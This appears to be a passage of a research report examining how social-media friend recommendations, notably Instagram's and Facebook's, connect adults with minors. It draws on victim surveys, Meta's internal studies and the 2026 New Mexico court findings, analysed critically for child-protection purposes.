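A place manager may not want to change the rules if that would reduce business. A bar owner, for example, may not want to stop serving drunk customers. In the 2023 test, Snapchat measured success by the number of friendships made, and Shi and colleagues describe friends as critical to keeping users engaged. Requiring a mutual friend for every suggestion could have led to fewer new friendships.

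The New Mexico court heard more direct evidence about Meta. A 2020 presentation called interactions the "currency" of Instagram for teenagers and linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. Another, from 2023, acknowledged that teenagers had worse safety experiences than adults and that engagement had an especially strong influence on what the system ranked highly for them. Arvind Narayanan, the expert on algorithms, found that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments. This could bias decisions even if everyone involved meant well, because a drop in follows shows up within days, while grooming may take months and never appear in the data.

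The evidence establishes that Meta has a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that the company kept a feature because offenders used it. Meta also has a business reason to keep parents' trust. Davis testified in Nevada that the company spent $20 billion on safety and security between 2016 and 2023, though that figure doesn't measure how well the protection worked. The conflict of interest is a reason not to leave it entirely to the platform to choose safety measures or measure their effects.

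A place manager can also weaken other guardians by keeping them uninformed. One of Eck's explanations for persistent problems is that the people who could intervene never hear of the offences. The New Mexico court found that Meta's failure to provide accurate and accessible information made it harder for parents, teachers and others to protect children. Meta did publish reports on how it enforced its rules, but finding them took several steps. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that the reports measured how well the company detected problems, not how common the problems were. The court drew a related comparison with physical businesses, which can be liable for repeated breaches of the law on their premises.

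### Guardians that platforms can add

A platform can also detect patterns that no parent could, such as an unknown adult sending friend requests to forty children who don't know one another. Davis told the Nevada Eighth Judicial District Court that Meta uses about 60 such signals to remove suspicious accounts, restrict their access to minors, or show a minor a notice that encourages them to block or report someone. These signals don't depend on reading messages, so they still work when messages are encrypted.

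The embeddings used to recommend strangers to each other can also help a platform detect offenders. *GiGL* reports that Snapchat added its friend-suggestion embeddings to a system for detecting bad actors and improved two of the system's measures by 26% and 27%. The paper doesn't specify the measures, so the number of offences prevented, if any, can't be estimated from this result.

A system that detects offenders by their behaviour can't respond until they have done something suspicious. Davis acknowledged this, and could not say how many offenders had evaded Meta's measures. Warnings leave the decision to a child who may already trust the offender. The New Mexico court ordered Meta to make its warnings urge the child more strongly to end the conversation, and to make the option of continuing much less prominent. It also required a parent's consent to loosen the default protections, and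 human review of reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours. The consent rule helps most in families where a parent is attentive and safe, but the review doesn't depend on the family.

Snapchat's engineers also mention the possibility of training friend suggestions on users' decisions to ignore or block someone. If several children blocked the same adult, the system could learn to suggest that adult less often to similar children, including those who have no mutual friend to warn them.

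## What victim surveys show about exposure and guardianship online

Researchers have tested routine activity theory online mainly by asking people about their habits and any crimes they have suffered. *Routine Activity Theory* (Madero-Hernandez and Fisher, 2012) lists four things that researchers try to measure: closeness to likely offenders, exposure to them, target attractiveness, and guardianship. For the internet, exposure usually means the hours someone spends online or the activities they take part in, and closeness means contact with strangers. Researchers typically judge attractiveness by the personal information someone posts, and guardianship by security software or cautious habits.

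These measures differ greatly from E in the harm formula, which counts how often a system shows an offender and a target to each other. A teenager who messages classmates for three hours a day scores high on time online but may rarely be shown to strangers. *Routine citizen Internet practices and cyber victimization*, a statewide survey in Virginia, found that time online was a poor indicator of exposure to offenders. Contact with strangers seems to be a better indicator. In *Adolescent Online Victimization*, Marcum (2009) surveyed college students and found that the most consistent predictors of victimization were giving personal information to online contacts and talking with people met online.

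### Dating platforms in Australia

The Australian Institute of Criminology (2022) surveyed 9,987 adults in Australia who had used a dating app or website in the previous five years. *Routine online activities and vulnerability to dating app facilitated sexual violence* (Wolbers and Dowling, 2024) used the answers to test the theory. The survey asked about 22 kinds of harm by someone met through a dating platform. Fourteen took place online, from persistent unwanted contact to threats, and eight took place in person, such as sexual assault and stalking. 73% of respondents had experienced at least one kind of harm, and 34% had experienced harm in person.

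Wolbers and Dowling sorted respondents into three levels: no harm, harm online only, and harm in person. They estimated how each habit changed the odds of being at a higher level, holding the other habits and several personal characteristics constant. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 2 means the odds double.

| Habit | Odds ratio | Predicted probability of harm in person |
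|---|---|---|
| Using a platform more than once an hour, rather than once a week or less | 2.3 | 51% rather than 34% |
| Talking to matches on other platforms very often, rather than never | 2.0 | 45% rather than 32% |
| Linking a social media account | 1.8 | 45% rather than 33% |
| Using several dating platforms at once | 1.6 | 43% rather than 33% |
| Paying for a service | 1.5 | 44% rather than 37% |
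| Listing interests on the profile | 0.8 | 39% rather than 44% |

The results for exposure fit the theory. The results for suitability are mixed. Listing interests was associated with lower risk, while including identifying details, such as a full name or location, made no significant difference. Personal characteristics mattered at least as much as habits. Heterosexual women had 2.7 times the odds of heterosexual men, First Nations respondents had 3.0 times the odds of other respondents, and people with a disability had 2.2 times the odds of people without one.

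Frequent users probably also meet more people. Even if each meeting carries the same risk, someone who goes on twice as many dates will come to harm more often. Wolbers and Dowling had no count of meetings, so they couldn't separate the effect of the number of meetings from the effect of the risk of each one. A platform's choice of matches could affect both the number and the risk.

The link with other messaging services could reflect the loss of guardians, since those services may moderate less than a dating app does. But people also tend to swap numbers when they are about to meet, and in-person harm requires a meeting. The order of events is uncertain because the habits and the harm both fall within the same five years. Wolbers and Dowling note that some users may have started paying to get safety features after a bad experience. The sample was also not random, and only 5% of the people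 contacted completed the survey.

### Fraud, hacking and malware

*Routine Online Activity and Internet Fraud Targeting* (Pratt, Holtfreter and Reisig, 2010) used a representative survey of 922 adults in Florida from 2004 and 2005. It measured attempted fraud, whether or not it succeeded. About 15% of respondents had been targets of consumer fraud in the previous year, but only 3% had been targeted through the internet. People who bought from websites had 3.9 times the odds of being an internet target, a large effect estimated from only about 28 targets.

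Younger and better-educated people were more likely to be targets of fraud, but this difference disappeared once Pratt and colleagues accounted for hours online and purchases. In the Australian study, large differences between groups remained after similar adjustments. This may be because a fraudster who emails thousands of people reaches whoever is online, while a sexual offender chooses a person. If so, habits would explain exposure to fraud better than they explain a sexual offender's choice of victim.

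*A routine activity perspective on online victimisation* (Reyns, 2015) analysed phishing, hacking and malware in Canada's 2009 General Social Survey. Making bookings online, using social networks and having personal information posted online were each associated with a higher risk of all three. Guardianship was too, although routine activity theory predicts that it lowers risk.

Most of these studies surveyed people only once. Guerra and Ingram (2020), in *Assessing the Relationship between Lifestyle Routine Activities Theory and Online Victimization*, followed a nationally representative Dutch panel over three waves, so they could check whether habits or victimisation came first. Only exposure predicted later hacking or malware. Victims of either later increased both their protection and their exposure, and they concluded that victimisation changed people's habits more than habits explained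 victimisation. Mikkola, Kaakinen and colleagues (2024), in *Cybercrime target exposure, suitability, personality and victimization*, surveyed 650 Finnish workers seven times and found that both exposure and suitability were associated with a higher risk of victimisation. They compared people with one another, so their analysis doesn't establish that someone's risk rises after they change their habits.

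Exposure is therefore the most consistent predictor, at least when researchers measure particular activities instead of hours online. Suitability predicts harm in some studies but not in others, and guardianship is the least reliable predictor. Even for exposure, the findings are mixed. Ahmad and Thurasamy (2022) undertook *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* because earlier tests had disagreed. Much of this evidence also concerns hacking and malware, which need no contact between two people, so it is a limited guide to grooming.

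### Why protection can appear to increase risk

People often install protection after they have been harmed, and this alone can make effective protection look harmful. Suppose 200 people out of 1,000 have security software at the start of a year, and the software halves the risk of an attack from 10% to 5%. During the year, attackers harm 10 of the 200 protected people and 80 of the 800 others. Half of those 80 then install the software. A researcher who surveys everyone at the end of the year finds 240 people with the software, of whom 50 were victims, and 760 without it, of whom 40 were victims. The rates are 21% with the software and 5% without it, so the software appears to have quadrupled the risk when it actually halved it.

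The Dutch panel supports this explanation, but there are others. Security software alerts users to attacks that unprotected people never notice, so its users may report more of them. People who do a lot online may also have more protection and be victimized more often.

Measuring behaviour before victimisation does not fully solve the problem. In *Explaining cybercrime victimization using a longitudinal population-based survey experiment*, van 't Hoff-de Goede, van de Weijer and Leukfeldt (2024) tested how 1,886 people behaved, including how strong a password they chose and how they handled a phishing email, and asked them a year later whether they had experienced cybercrime. Few of the protective behaviours were related to later victimisation, and most of the factors that did matter were related to only one type of crime.

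More seriously, these measures mostly leave out the people nearby who serve as guardians in the original theory. Antivirus software does not stop an adult from befriending a child. To measure guardianship in that case, a researcher would need to know whether a mutual friend, a parent or a moderator could see the contact when it began. The weak results for software and passwords are therefore little help in judging whether removing mutual friends or bystanders makes grooming easier.

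### Instagram's 2021 survey

In the summer of 2021, Instagram ran an internal survey that a court filing later made public (Instagram, 2024). Its researchers asked each user in a random sample about five of 22 kinds of bad experience. One question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Respondents could answer that this had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or not at all.

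After Babel's *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram*, an account by Arturo Béjar, who also described the findings to the U.S. Senate, reports that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received sexual advances in the past week. The survey covered 22 experiences but asked each respondent about only five. Among users aged 13 to 15, 54.1% reported at least one of their five in the past week, compared with 57.3% at 16 and 17, 55.7% from 18 to 21, and 31.2% at 45 and over. These figures therefore understate how many people had any of the 22 experiences. They also leave out the third of respondents who stopped before the question about age.

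A Meta spokesman replied, in Afriday News' *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), that the survey covered users worldwide and didn't precisely define unwanted advances. The company had also revised its initial figures down. The imprecise definition is a fair criticism, since one respondent might count a clumsy compliment from a classmate and another only an explicit message from an adult. But it creates more doubt about how serious the advances were than about whether they happened, because users don't need a definition to know that an advance was unwanted.

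Instagram also asked about the sender. Among respondents of all ages who had received unwanted advances in the past week, 93.8% said they didn't know the person, and only 2.1% knew them offline. None of the twelve experiences for which Instagram asked about this relationship involved strangers more often. Of those who had received unwanted advances, 68.6% said it happened in direct messages. The high share of strangers is what we would expect if the service brought strangers together, but also if offenders found people by searching.

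The researchers did not ask whether the sender seemed to be an adult. Three advocacy groups later surveyed Instagram users aged 13 to 15, and nearly 60% of those who had received unwanted messages believed the senders were adults, TIME reported. Meta disputed the survey, calling it biased.

### Offenders whom children already knew

In national surveys of sexual abuse, however, most victims of online abuse seem to have known the offender offline. Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn (2022), in *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US*, asked 2,639 Americans aged 18 to 28 about events before they turned 18. They counted 15.6% as victims of online child sexual abuse, a category that included threats to share sexual images, misuse of images by other teenagers, and grooming. Of these victims, 62% reported an offender they knew offline, often a partner, and only 11% reported someone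 they knew only online.

The two surveys disagree less than these numbers suggest, because the share of strangers depends heavily on which events count.

| Survey and event | Knew the offender offline | Knew them only online | Didn't know them, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: unwanted sexual advances | 2.1% | about 4% | 93.8% |
| Finkelhor and colleagues: online solicitation | 23.5% | 1.7% | 74.8% |
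| Same survey: threats to share sexual images | 45.8% | 13.6% | 40.6% |
| Same survey: online child sexual abuse | 62.0% | 11.0% | 34.1% |
| Same survey: grooming by an adult | 79.5% | 18.7% | 5.7% |

(Some rows add up to more than 100% because a respondent could report more than one episode.)

Online solicitation, which covers unwanted sexual talk, questions and requests, is the category most like Instagram's unwanted advances. In both, most recipients could not identify the sender. The American survey left most of these solicitations out of its narrower categories. Because many episodes were brief and their source was unknown, it counted a solicitation as grooming or abuse only if the victim could tell that it came from an adult. This rule reasonably avoids calling every rude message abuse, but it also removes many strangers from the count.

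In *When Is Online Sexual Solicitation of a Minor Considered Sexual Abuse?*, Finkelhor, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 25 surveys and found that nine counted only solicitation by adults, while the rest also counted solicitation by young people. They warn that prevalence estimates can change greatly depending on choices like this and on how researchers treat missing answers.

The surveys also cover different periods. Instagram's 13% is for a single week, while 22.5% of the American respondents recalled any online solicitation during childhood. Adults may have forgotten minor approaches from ten years earlier. The same teenagers may also receive advances week after week, so multiplying a weekly rate by 52 would badly exaggerate the number of children affected.

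Other research also finds that victims often know the offender. *Perpetrators' Identity in Online Crimes Against Children* (Sutton and Finkelhor, 2023) combined 32 studies and found that 68% of identified offenders were acquaintances or relatives and 44% were under 18. If victims could not identify the offender in a third of cases, however, those acquaintances and relatives would make up only about 45% of all offenders. Across 11 countries, Safe Online (2023) reported that most children knew the offender, and that strangers were more common only in Malaysia and the Philippines.

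### What this implies for recommendation

If a teenager's boyfriend from the same class shares her photographs, a friend suggestion can't have introduced them. The largest recent set of cases gives an idea of how much abuse happens between people whom recommendation did not introduce. In *Youth-Produced Images Are the Majority of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, Finkelhor, Colburn and colleagues (2026) collected 3,254 episodes of image-based abuse from 2,083 young adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The victim had known the offender offline in about 43% of the episodes and had not in 16%. In the remaining 41%, the offender's identity or age was unknown or missing.

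People the victim did not know offline were therefore responsible for between 16% and 57% of the episodes. Recommendation could account for only part of that share, because strangers also meet through games, group chats and searches. Some of the unidentified offenders may also be people the victim knew, since a classmate has good reason to use a false name.

But a person "known offline" could have first met the victim online. Finkelhor and colleagues asked whether the victim knew the person offline "before it happened", meaning before the abuse. If an app suggested an adult to a girl, the two met in person a month later, and he then pressured her for pictures, she would correctly answer yes. The dating partners and friends in the survey may therefore include some people whom victims met through a recommender.

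Records of how victims and offenders first met are rare. *Online-Initiated Contact and Child Sexual Abuse Severity* (Aslan, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) used such records to review 1,511 cases of suspected child sexual abuse that authorities in Turkey referred to one centre in 2017 and 2018. Victim and offender had first met online in 91 cases (6.0%). In those 91 cases, 81.3% of the children described the offender as a friend or boyfriend, and the records listed only 7.7% of the offenders as strangers. These figures suggest that a researcher who asked these children only whether they knew the offender would have missed most of the online meetings.

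Even if recommendation algorithms had led to every online meeting in the same study, they would have been involved in at most 6% of the cases. That figure can't be applied directly to grooming on Instagram today, because it covers sexual abuse of every kind, much of it by relatives and neighbours, and comes from before short videos by strangers filled most feeds.

Aslan and colleagues found that penetrative abuse occurred in 54.9% of the cases that began online and 26.9% of the others, so counting cases may understate the harm of abuse that begins online. They did not adjust for age, though, and children under nine were much rarer in the online group. Wolak and Finkelhor (2013), in *Are crimes by online predators different from crimes by sex offenders*, compared offenders who had met young people online with offenders who already knew them in person, and concluded that the first group should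 not be treated as more dangerous.

A small share can still mean many children. In the 2022 American survey, 5.4% of respondents had experienced grooming by an adult, and 18.7% of those reported grooming by an adult they knew only online, which is about 1% of all respondents. Recommendation probably plays no part in most sexual abuse of children. It could play a large part in unwanted advances from strangers, but the surveys don't measure how large.

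### Asking how they met

Researchers almost never ask how the offender and the victim were first shown to each other. Instagram came close in its survey, which asked users about the sender's relationship to them and where in the app the advance took place. But an answer such as "direct messages" doesn't explain how the sender found the account. In the Australian study, every offender had met the victim through a dating platform, but nobody asked whether the platform had recommended one to the other.

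A better question might read:

> Think of the first time you and this person came across each other, before either of you sent a message. How did it happen?

The respondent would choose one answer:

- We already knew each other offline.
- Someone I knew introduced us.
- An app suggested this person's account to me.
- I saw this person's post, video or comment in a feed.
- I searched for this person or for something they had posted.
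- We were in the same game, group or chat.
- This person contacted me first, and I don't know how they found me.
- Something else, or I don't remember.

Two follow-up questions could measure guardianship at the time of contact: "At that time, did you have any friends in common on the app?" and "Did anyone else know that you were in contact?" Protection adopted after the harm would then not distort the answers.

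Victims can't see what an app showed the offender, so the third and fourth answers would miss many introductions. Adding the victims who don't know how the offender found them would give a rough upper estimate. The researcher should also ask the same question about a recent new contact who caused no trouble. If suggestions began 40% of harmful contacts and 20% of harmless ones, the lift would be 2. If they began 40% of both, suggestions would be a common way to meet people but no more common among harmful contacts than harmless ones.

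With the respondent's consent, a platform could then check whether it had shown either account to the other before the first message. This would work best for recent contacts, because an adult recalling a childhood meeting may be describing an app that no longer exists.

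## What Meta's own measurements showed about adults and minors

A company can look up what its app showed the people who approached victims, which the victims themselves can't see. Meta's staff did so several times between 2019 and 2022, and lawsuits have since made some of the results public. Most appear as short passages that lawyers chose to quote from internal documents, so they include much less detail about method than a published study would.

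### The June 2019 study

In June 2019, Meta executives shared a report titled "Inappropriate Interactions with Children on Instagram", which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presented in May 2025 at its antitrust trial against Meta. The company used the term "groomers" for accounts it had identified as behaving in a predatory way towards children. According to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025), minors made up 27% of the follow recommendations that Instagram showed to groomers, compared with 7% of those it showed to all adults. Over three months, Instagram recommended about 2 million minors' accounts to groomers.

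Minors made up 27% of the recommendations shown to labelled accounts and 7% of those shown to adults in general, a lift of about 3.9. These shares don't show how many recommendations each group received. If the labelled accounts used Instagram more than other adults did, they saw more than 3.9 times as many minors.

Norring (2026), whose son died from a counterfeit pill sold by a dealer he met through Snapchat, gave a US Senate subcommittee a packet of company documents that quotes more of the findings. Recommendations of minors to groomers led to a follow request 22% of the time. The packet also describes a 2019 test in which Instagram recommended a minor to an account that behaved like a groomer's. Staff investigated and concluded that the algorithms had "worked as intended". The exposure model would predict this result, since a system can produce such matches without any fault in its code.

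New Mexico's First Judicial District Court quotes the June 2019 document as reporting that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers. The wording may explain why this differs from the 27% figure. A child recommended to five groomers might count once in a share of people but five times in a share of recommendations. "Teenagers" could also include 18-year-olds and leave out children under 13. The difference hardly matters, because the lift is between 3.7 and 3.9 with either figure.

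After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem* places the 2 million minors and the 22% in 2023, but both figures appear in the 2019 report. The date matters because Meta says it introduced technology in 2021 to stop recommending minors to suspicious adults. Figures from 2023 would suggest that this technology had failed, but the 2019 figures predate it and can't show whether it worked.

The report also analysed 3.7 million user reports of inappropriate comments. About a third came from minors, and 54% of the minors who reported a comment reported an adult. Many of the others presumably reported people their own age, which fits the victim surveys. The user reports don't show how the adults found the minors.

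### Follow requests and children

Norring's packet multiplies 2 million by 22% and concludes that roughly 440,000 children received follow requests from groomers in three months. The calculation doesn't work, because the 2 million are minors and the 22% is a share of recommendations. Instagram can recommend the same child to many adults, so there were probably far more than 2 million recommendations.

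If Instagram had recommended each minor exactly once, 440,000 would be right. Suppose instead that it recommended each one to five groomers, and that each recommendation had an independent 22% chance of leading to a request. The 10 million recommendations would produce 2.2 million requests, and the share of minors who received at least one would be:

1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 71%

That is about 1.4 million children.

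The number could also be much lower than 440,000. Suppose Instagram recommended 1.9 million of the minors once each and the other 100,000 fifty times each, for a total of 6.9 million recommendations. If 22% of these led to requests, all to the second group, about 1.5 million requests would go to only 100,000 children. Some clustering is likely, since recommendations became concentrated on well-connected accounts in the simulations by Fabbri and colleagues.

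If Instagram recommended each of nearly 2 million minors to groomers at least once, and 22% of those recommendations led to a request, groomers made at least about 440,000 requests. That is a large number, though it is unclear how many children received them.

The number of accounts may also differ from the number of children, because a child with two accounts could count twice and a child who claimed to be an adult might not count at all. A follow request may not lead to a conversation, since the child can ignore it. But anyone can follow a public Instagram account without asking, so if the staff counted only formal requests, they left out every groomer who followed a child's public account.

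### Who counted as a groomer

The label "groomer" didn't require a conviction, and its reliability depends on which behaviour staff used to assign it. Accounts that had sent sexual messages to minors would include few innocent adults, but accounts that contacted unusually many minors could include innocent adults such as football coaches.

A label based on contact would also make the comparison partly circular. Instagram recommends accounts similar to those a user already follows, so any group of adults chosen for contacting minors will tend to see more minors. The 27% would still be accurate for what these adults saw, but it wouldn't show that the system treated predatory adults differently from others who know many children. A better comparison group would be adults who follow as many minors and have done nothing wrong.

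Staff may also have labelled some accounts as groomers because of how they treated a child whom Instagram had already recommended to them. In those cases, the recommendation would have contributed to the behaviour that led to the label.

Age could make the lift look either too large or too small. An 18-year-old may have dozens of friends who are 17, while a 60-year-old usually has few, so a recommender will probably show more minors to the 18-year-old. Suppose that minors make up 19% of recommendations to adults aged 18 to 20 and 4% of recommendations to older adults. If the younger group receives a fifth of all recommendations to adults, the overall share is:

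0.2 × 19% + 0.8 × 4% = 7%

If every groomer were aged 18 to 20, the fair comparison would be with 19%, and the lift would fall to 1.4. If every groomer were older, it would be with 4%, and the lift would rise to almost 7. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the result could depend on age. The published figures compare groomers only with adults as a whole.

Minors made up 27% of the people Instagram recommended to accounts it considered predatory. That would be harmful even if the lift compared with other adults were only 1.4. The company had already identified these accounts, so it could have stopped the recommendations without knowing the right comparison group.

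### People You May Know

In October 2020, a Meta employee wrote in an internal chat that People You May Know, Facebook's feature for suggesting friends, was "responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections". The New Mexico court quotes the message, and so does *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that several American school districts filed in a separate lawsuit.

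The Instagram study mainly counted what groomers saw, whereas the 80% figure describes how harmful connections began, which the victim surveys did not cover. This makes it the most direct evidence that recommendation is a common route to harmful contact. However, the figure comes from a single remark in a chat. The employee offered it as an example, without defining "violating" or giving a period or sample size. It can only cover connections that Meta had detected.

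The figure also has no baseline, such as the share of harmless connections between adults and minors that began with the feature. If that share was also about 80%, changing the feature could still affect most harmful connections, but it would affect most harmless ones too.

According to the same brief, another internal document acknowledges that Facebook was recommending minors to "potentially suspicious adults and vice versa" until at least the end of 2023. Norring's packet cites a 2024 document to argue that Meta only began to address the problem in the second half of 2023. If the documents are accurate, the danger lasted at least three years after the chat message, but they don't show that the feature was behind 80% of harmful connections throughout those years.

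### The 2022 audit

The school districts also allege that Meta conducted an internal audit in 2022 of Accounts You May Follow, Instagram's equivalent feature. According to the brief, as quoted by After Babel, the audit found that in one day Instagram had recommended to teenagers 1.4 million potential violators of its rules on inappropriate interactions with children. The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, calls them "potentially inappropriate adults" and says the audit "allegedly" found this.

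The audit concerned adults whom Instagram showed to teenagers, whereas in 2019 the staff had counted minors whom it showed to groomers. If the allegation is correct, Instagram recommended that many teenagers follow adults whom Meta already had some reason to distrust and whom the teenagers probably weren't looking for.

How serious this was depends on how accurately the "potential violator" label identified offenders. Suppose a platform has 100 million adult accounts, of which 100,000 belong to offenders. A detection system that catches 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.09 million accounts, and only about one in twelve would belong to an offender. A stricter system could flag mostly real offenders, but it would miss more of them. The label alone is therefore not enough to estimate how many offenders the teenagers saw.

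The audit also needs a comparison with all adults on Instagram. If Instagram recommended 20 million adults to teenagers that day, 7% of them were potential violators. If potential violators made up more than 7% of all adults on Instagram, the system showed teenagers fewer of them than random selection would have.

### Messages from adults

*Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* cites other measurements, which concern messages rather than recommendations. A 2019 analysis estimated that 3.5 million profiles were having inappropriate interactions with children through Instagram's direct messages. In 2020, staff found 38 times as many inappropriate adult-minor interactions there as on Facebook Messenger, yet Meta automatically removed 90 times fewer on Instagram. Norring's packet quotes an employee who put the number of victims at 500,000 a day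 in English-language markets alone.

The comparison with Messenger fits the idea that an app for following strangers creates more dangerous meetings than an app for talking to existing friends. But Instagram also had weaker enforcement, and probably more teenagers who received messages from people they didn't know, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of recommendations.

In March 2021, Meta announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who didn't follow them. The brief says that in February 2022 staff discovered that half of all message requests to teenagers still came from adults, partly because the restriction didn't cover senders whose age Meta couldn't predict. Some of these adults may have been 18-year-olds writing to classmates, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the requests were dangerous, but it does show that the restriction had large gaps.

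### Whether the recommendations caused contact

Meta's figures can't show whether groomers would have found the same children, or others, by searching, because none of the figures comes from an experiment that withheld recommendations from some users. Groomers acted on 22% of the recommendations, which suggests that they wanted to reach the accounts Instagram recommended, but offenders that eager might also be unusually willing to search.

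The 80% figure for People You May Know has the same limitation. If at least 75% of these connections would have happened anyway, as Sharma and colleagues estimated for clicks on Amazon, the feature would have caused at most 20% of all violating connections, compared with the full 80% if none would have happened anyway. This range is only an illustration, because shopping on Amazon is a poor guide to how strangers connect on Facebook.

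Meta's later restrictions could provide better evidence. When the company stopped recommending minors to suspicious adults, it could have checked whether the total number of new contacts between them fell, including those that began with a search. But without a randomised comparison group, other changes at the same time could also explain a fall.

### What the New Mexico jury and judge decided

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and won both parts of the case in 2026. In the first part, a jury found in March that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. The jury set the highest penalty for each violation, $5,000, for a total of $375 million.

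For the 75,000 figure, the judge told jurors to count people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of its risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had known, whether or not anyone had groomed them. According to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), the jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. The verdict concerned what Meta knew and told people, and the jurors didn't have to decide how many harmful contacts began with a recommendation.

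Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second part without a jury and issued his findings on August 6. Three of the paragraphs concern recommended connections:

- Paragraph 31 contains the finding that Meta's features recommend children and predators to each other when the algorithms predict engagement. It cites testimony from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that ranking has become better at understanding people's interests. Arturo Béjar testified that the product would be equally good at serving an interest in little girls.
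- Paragraph 32 finds that users who engage with minors' accounts receive recommendations of more such accounts and similar content. The judge supports this with the June 2019 document and the October 2020 chat.
- Paragraph 149 concludes that, in sextortion, grooming and similar exploitation, recommended connections between adults and adolescents create the most significant harm.

The finding about what the algorithms do is the best supported, because Meta's own tests showed the same pattern. Paragraph 149 goes further by ranking recommended connections above every other source of harm. It appears in the remedies part of the judgment and cites no measurement. The judge had heard an estimate that 70,784 children in New Mexico experienced technology-facilitated sexual abuse in 2023, but it isn't limited to abuse that began with a recommendation. That ranking is a reasonable reading of the testimony,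 but it doesn't give researchers a number they could use elsewhere.

The judge also didn't independently verify the figures he quoted. He found that an employee had written that People You May Know was behind 80% of violating connections, which is different from finding that the 80% was correct. The figures therefore have different standing:

| Figure | Origin | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 27% of recommendations to groomers were minors, compared with 7% for all adults | Instagram report, June 2019 | Evidence in the FTC's trial |
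| 26% of people recommended to groomers were teenagers | Instagram document, June 2019 | The New Mexico judge found that the document reported it |
| About 2 million minors recommended to groomers in three months | Instagram report, June 2019 | Evidence in the FTC's trial |
| 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request | Instagram report, June 2019 | Company document in Norring's packet |
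| People You May Know behind 80% of violating connections | Staff chat, October 2020 | The New Mexico judge found that an employee wrote it |
| 1.4 million potential violators recommended to teenagers in a day | Internal audit, 2022 | School districts' allegation |
| 3.5 million profiles interacting inappropriately with children | Internal analysis, 2019 | School districts' allegation |

The school districts' figures may be just as accurate as the others, since they also come from Meta's documents. But they appear in a brief, which argues one side's case, and the districts' lawyers chose which lines to quote. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, a federal court refused to decide one of the cases in the companies' favour without a trial. The ruling means that a jury could reasonably side with the district, not that the court accepted the figures.

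### Meta's replies and its appeal

When the FTC presented the 2019 report, a Meta spokesperson dismissed the agency's evidence as "out-of-context and years-old documents". The report's age is a good reason not to treat 27% as an estimate of what Instagram recommends today. It is a weaker objection to the claim that an engagement optimizer can match offenders with targets, because a system that did so in 2019 shows that this is possible.

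Meta also pointed to its later changes, Bloomberg Law reported. In 2021, it introduced technology to identify adults who had behaved suspiciously, such as those a teenager had blocked. The company says these adults can't find or follow teenagers, and that it doesn't recommend either group to the other. In September 2024, it launched Teen Accounts, which are private by default and limit who can message teenagers. Staff had proposed private accounts years earlier, but Meta shelved the idea. The New Mexico judge accepted that the company had made significant improvements during the lawsuit but still ordered further limits on recommendations.

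The 2022 audit and the documents about People You May Know suggest that the 2021 technology left gaps. They could be consistent with Meta's account of the technology if Meta introduced it on Instagram first, or if "potential violators" included adults whose behaviour wasn't suspicious enough to trigger it. Meta also says it began work in 2018 to restrict recommendations for potentially suspicious adults. If so, the 27% figure covers recommendations made after that work started, though perhaps before it had much effect on Instagram.

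Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, testified that the whole industry struggles to protect young people and that he believed no company had invested as much in the problem. He denied that Meta had starved Instagram's safety team. But an Instagram planning document for the first half of 2019 said limited resources ruled out "major proactive work" on some forms of child exploitation. In February 2019, Rosen wrote that the decision about Instagram's resources "was deliberate". Mark Zuckerberg had thought Instagram had another year or two to catch up with Facebook.

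In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people, which brought the total with the jury's penalties to $942 million. Meta said that it would appeal, that it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers, and that it would keep defending itself against claims that misrepresented the facts. Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026) reported that in October a New Mexico jury decided Meta should pay $25 billion in a separate privacy case. That verdict has no bearing on the findings about adults and minors.

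Meta has announced an appeal in the child-safety case. The judge's findings still stand, but a higher court could overturn them. Meta's obligations under the ruling last five years, and that period pauses during an appeal if it posts a bond.

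## What test accounts and network mapping reveal

Outside researchers can't look up a platform's records as Meta's staff did, but they can set up a test account, control what it does and record what the platform shows it. They can also map a network by starting from a few known accounts or videos and collecting others linked to them by follows or recommendations.

### How a test works

A test account is most informative when compared with a control account that differs from it in only one respect. Suppose researchers create 20 pairs of identical accounts and use one account in each pair to watch fishing videos. If fishing then makes up 12% of the recommendations to those accounts and 3% of the recommendations to the control accounts, the lift, or ratio between the two, is 4. Since the accounts in each pair differ in nothing else, the viewing must have caused the difference, unless it arose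 by chance.

*#BigTech @Minors* reports that accounts behaving like struggling teenagers received over 30% more problematic content and over 70% more distressing content than accounts behaving like other teenagers. The comparison did not require real teenagers to take part. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used simulated users partly because monitoring many real children would have been ethically difficult.

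The same approach can test systems that recommend people. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature in which some test accounts built their networks with the recommender's help and others without it. This design comes closest to showing whether offenders would find the same people without recommendations. None of the child exploitation investigations described below used it.

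### Networks selling abuse material on Instagram

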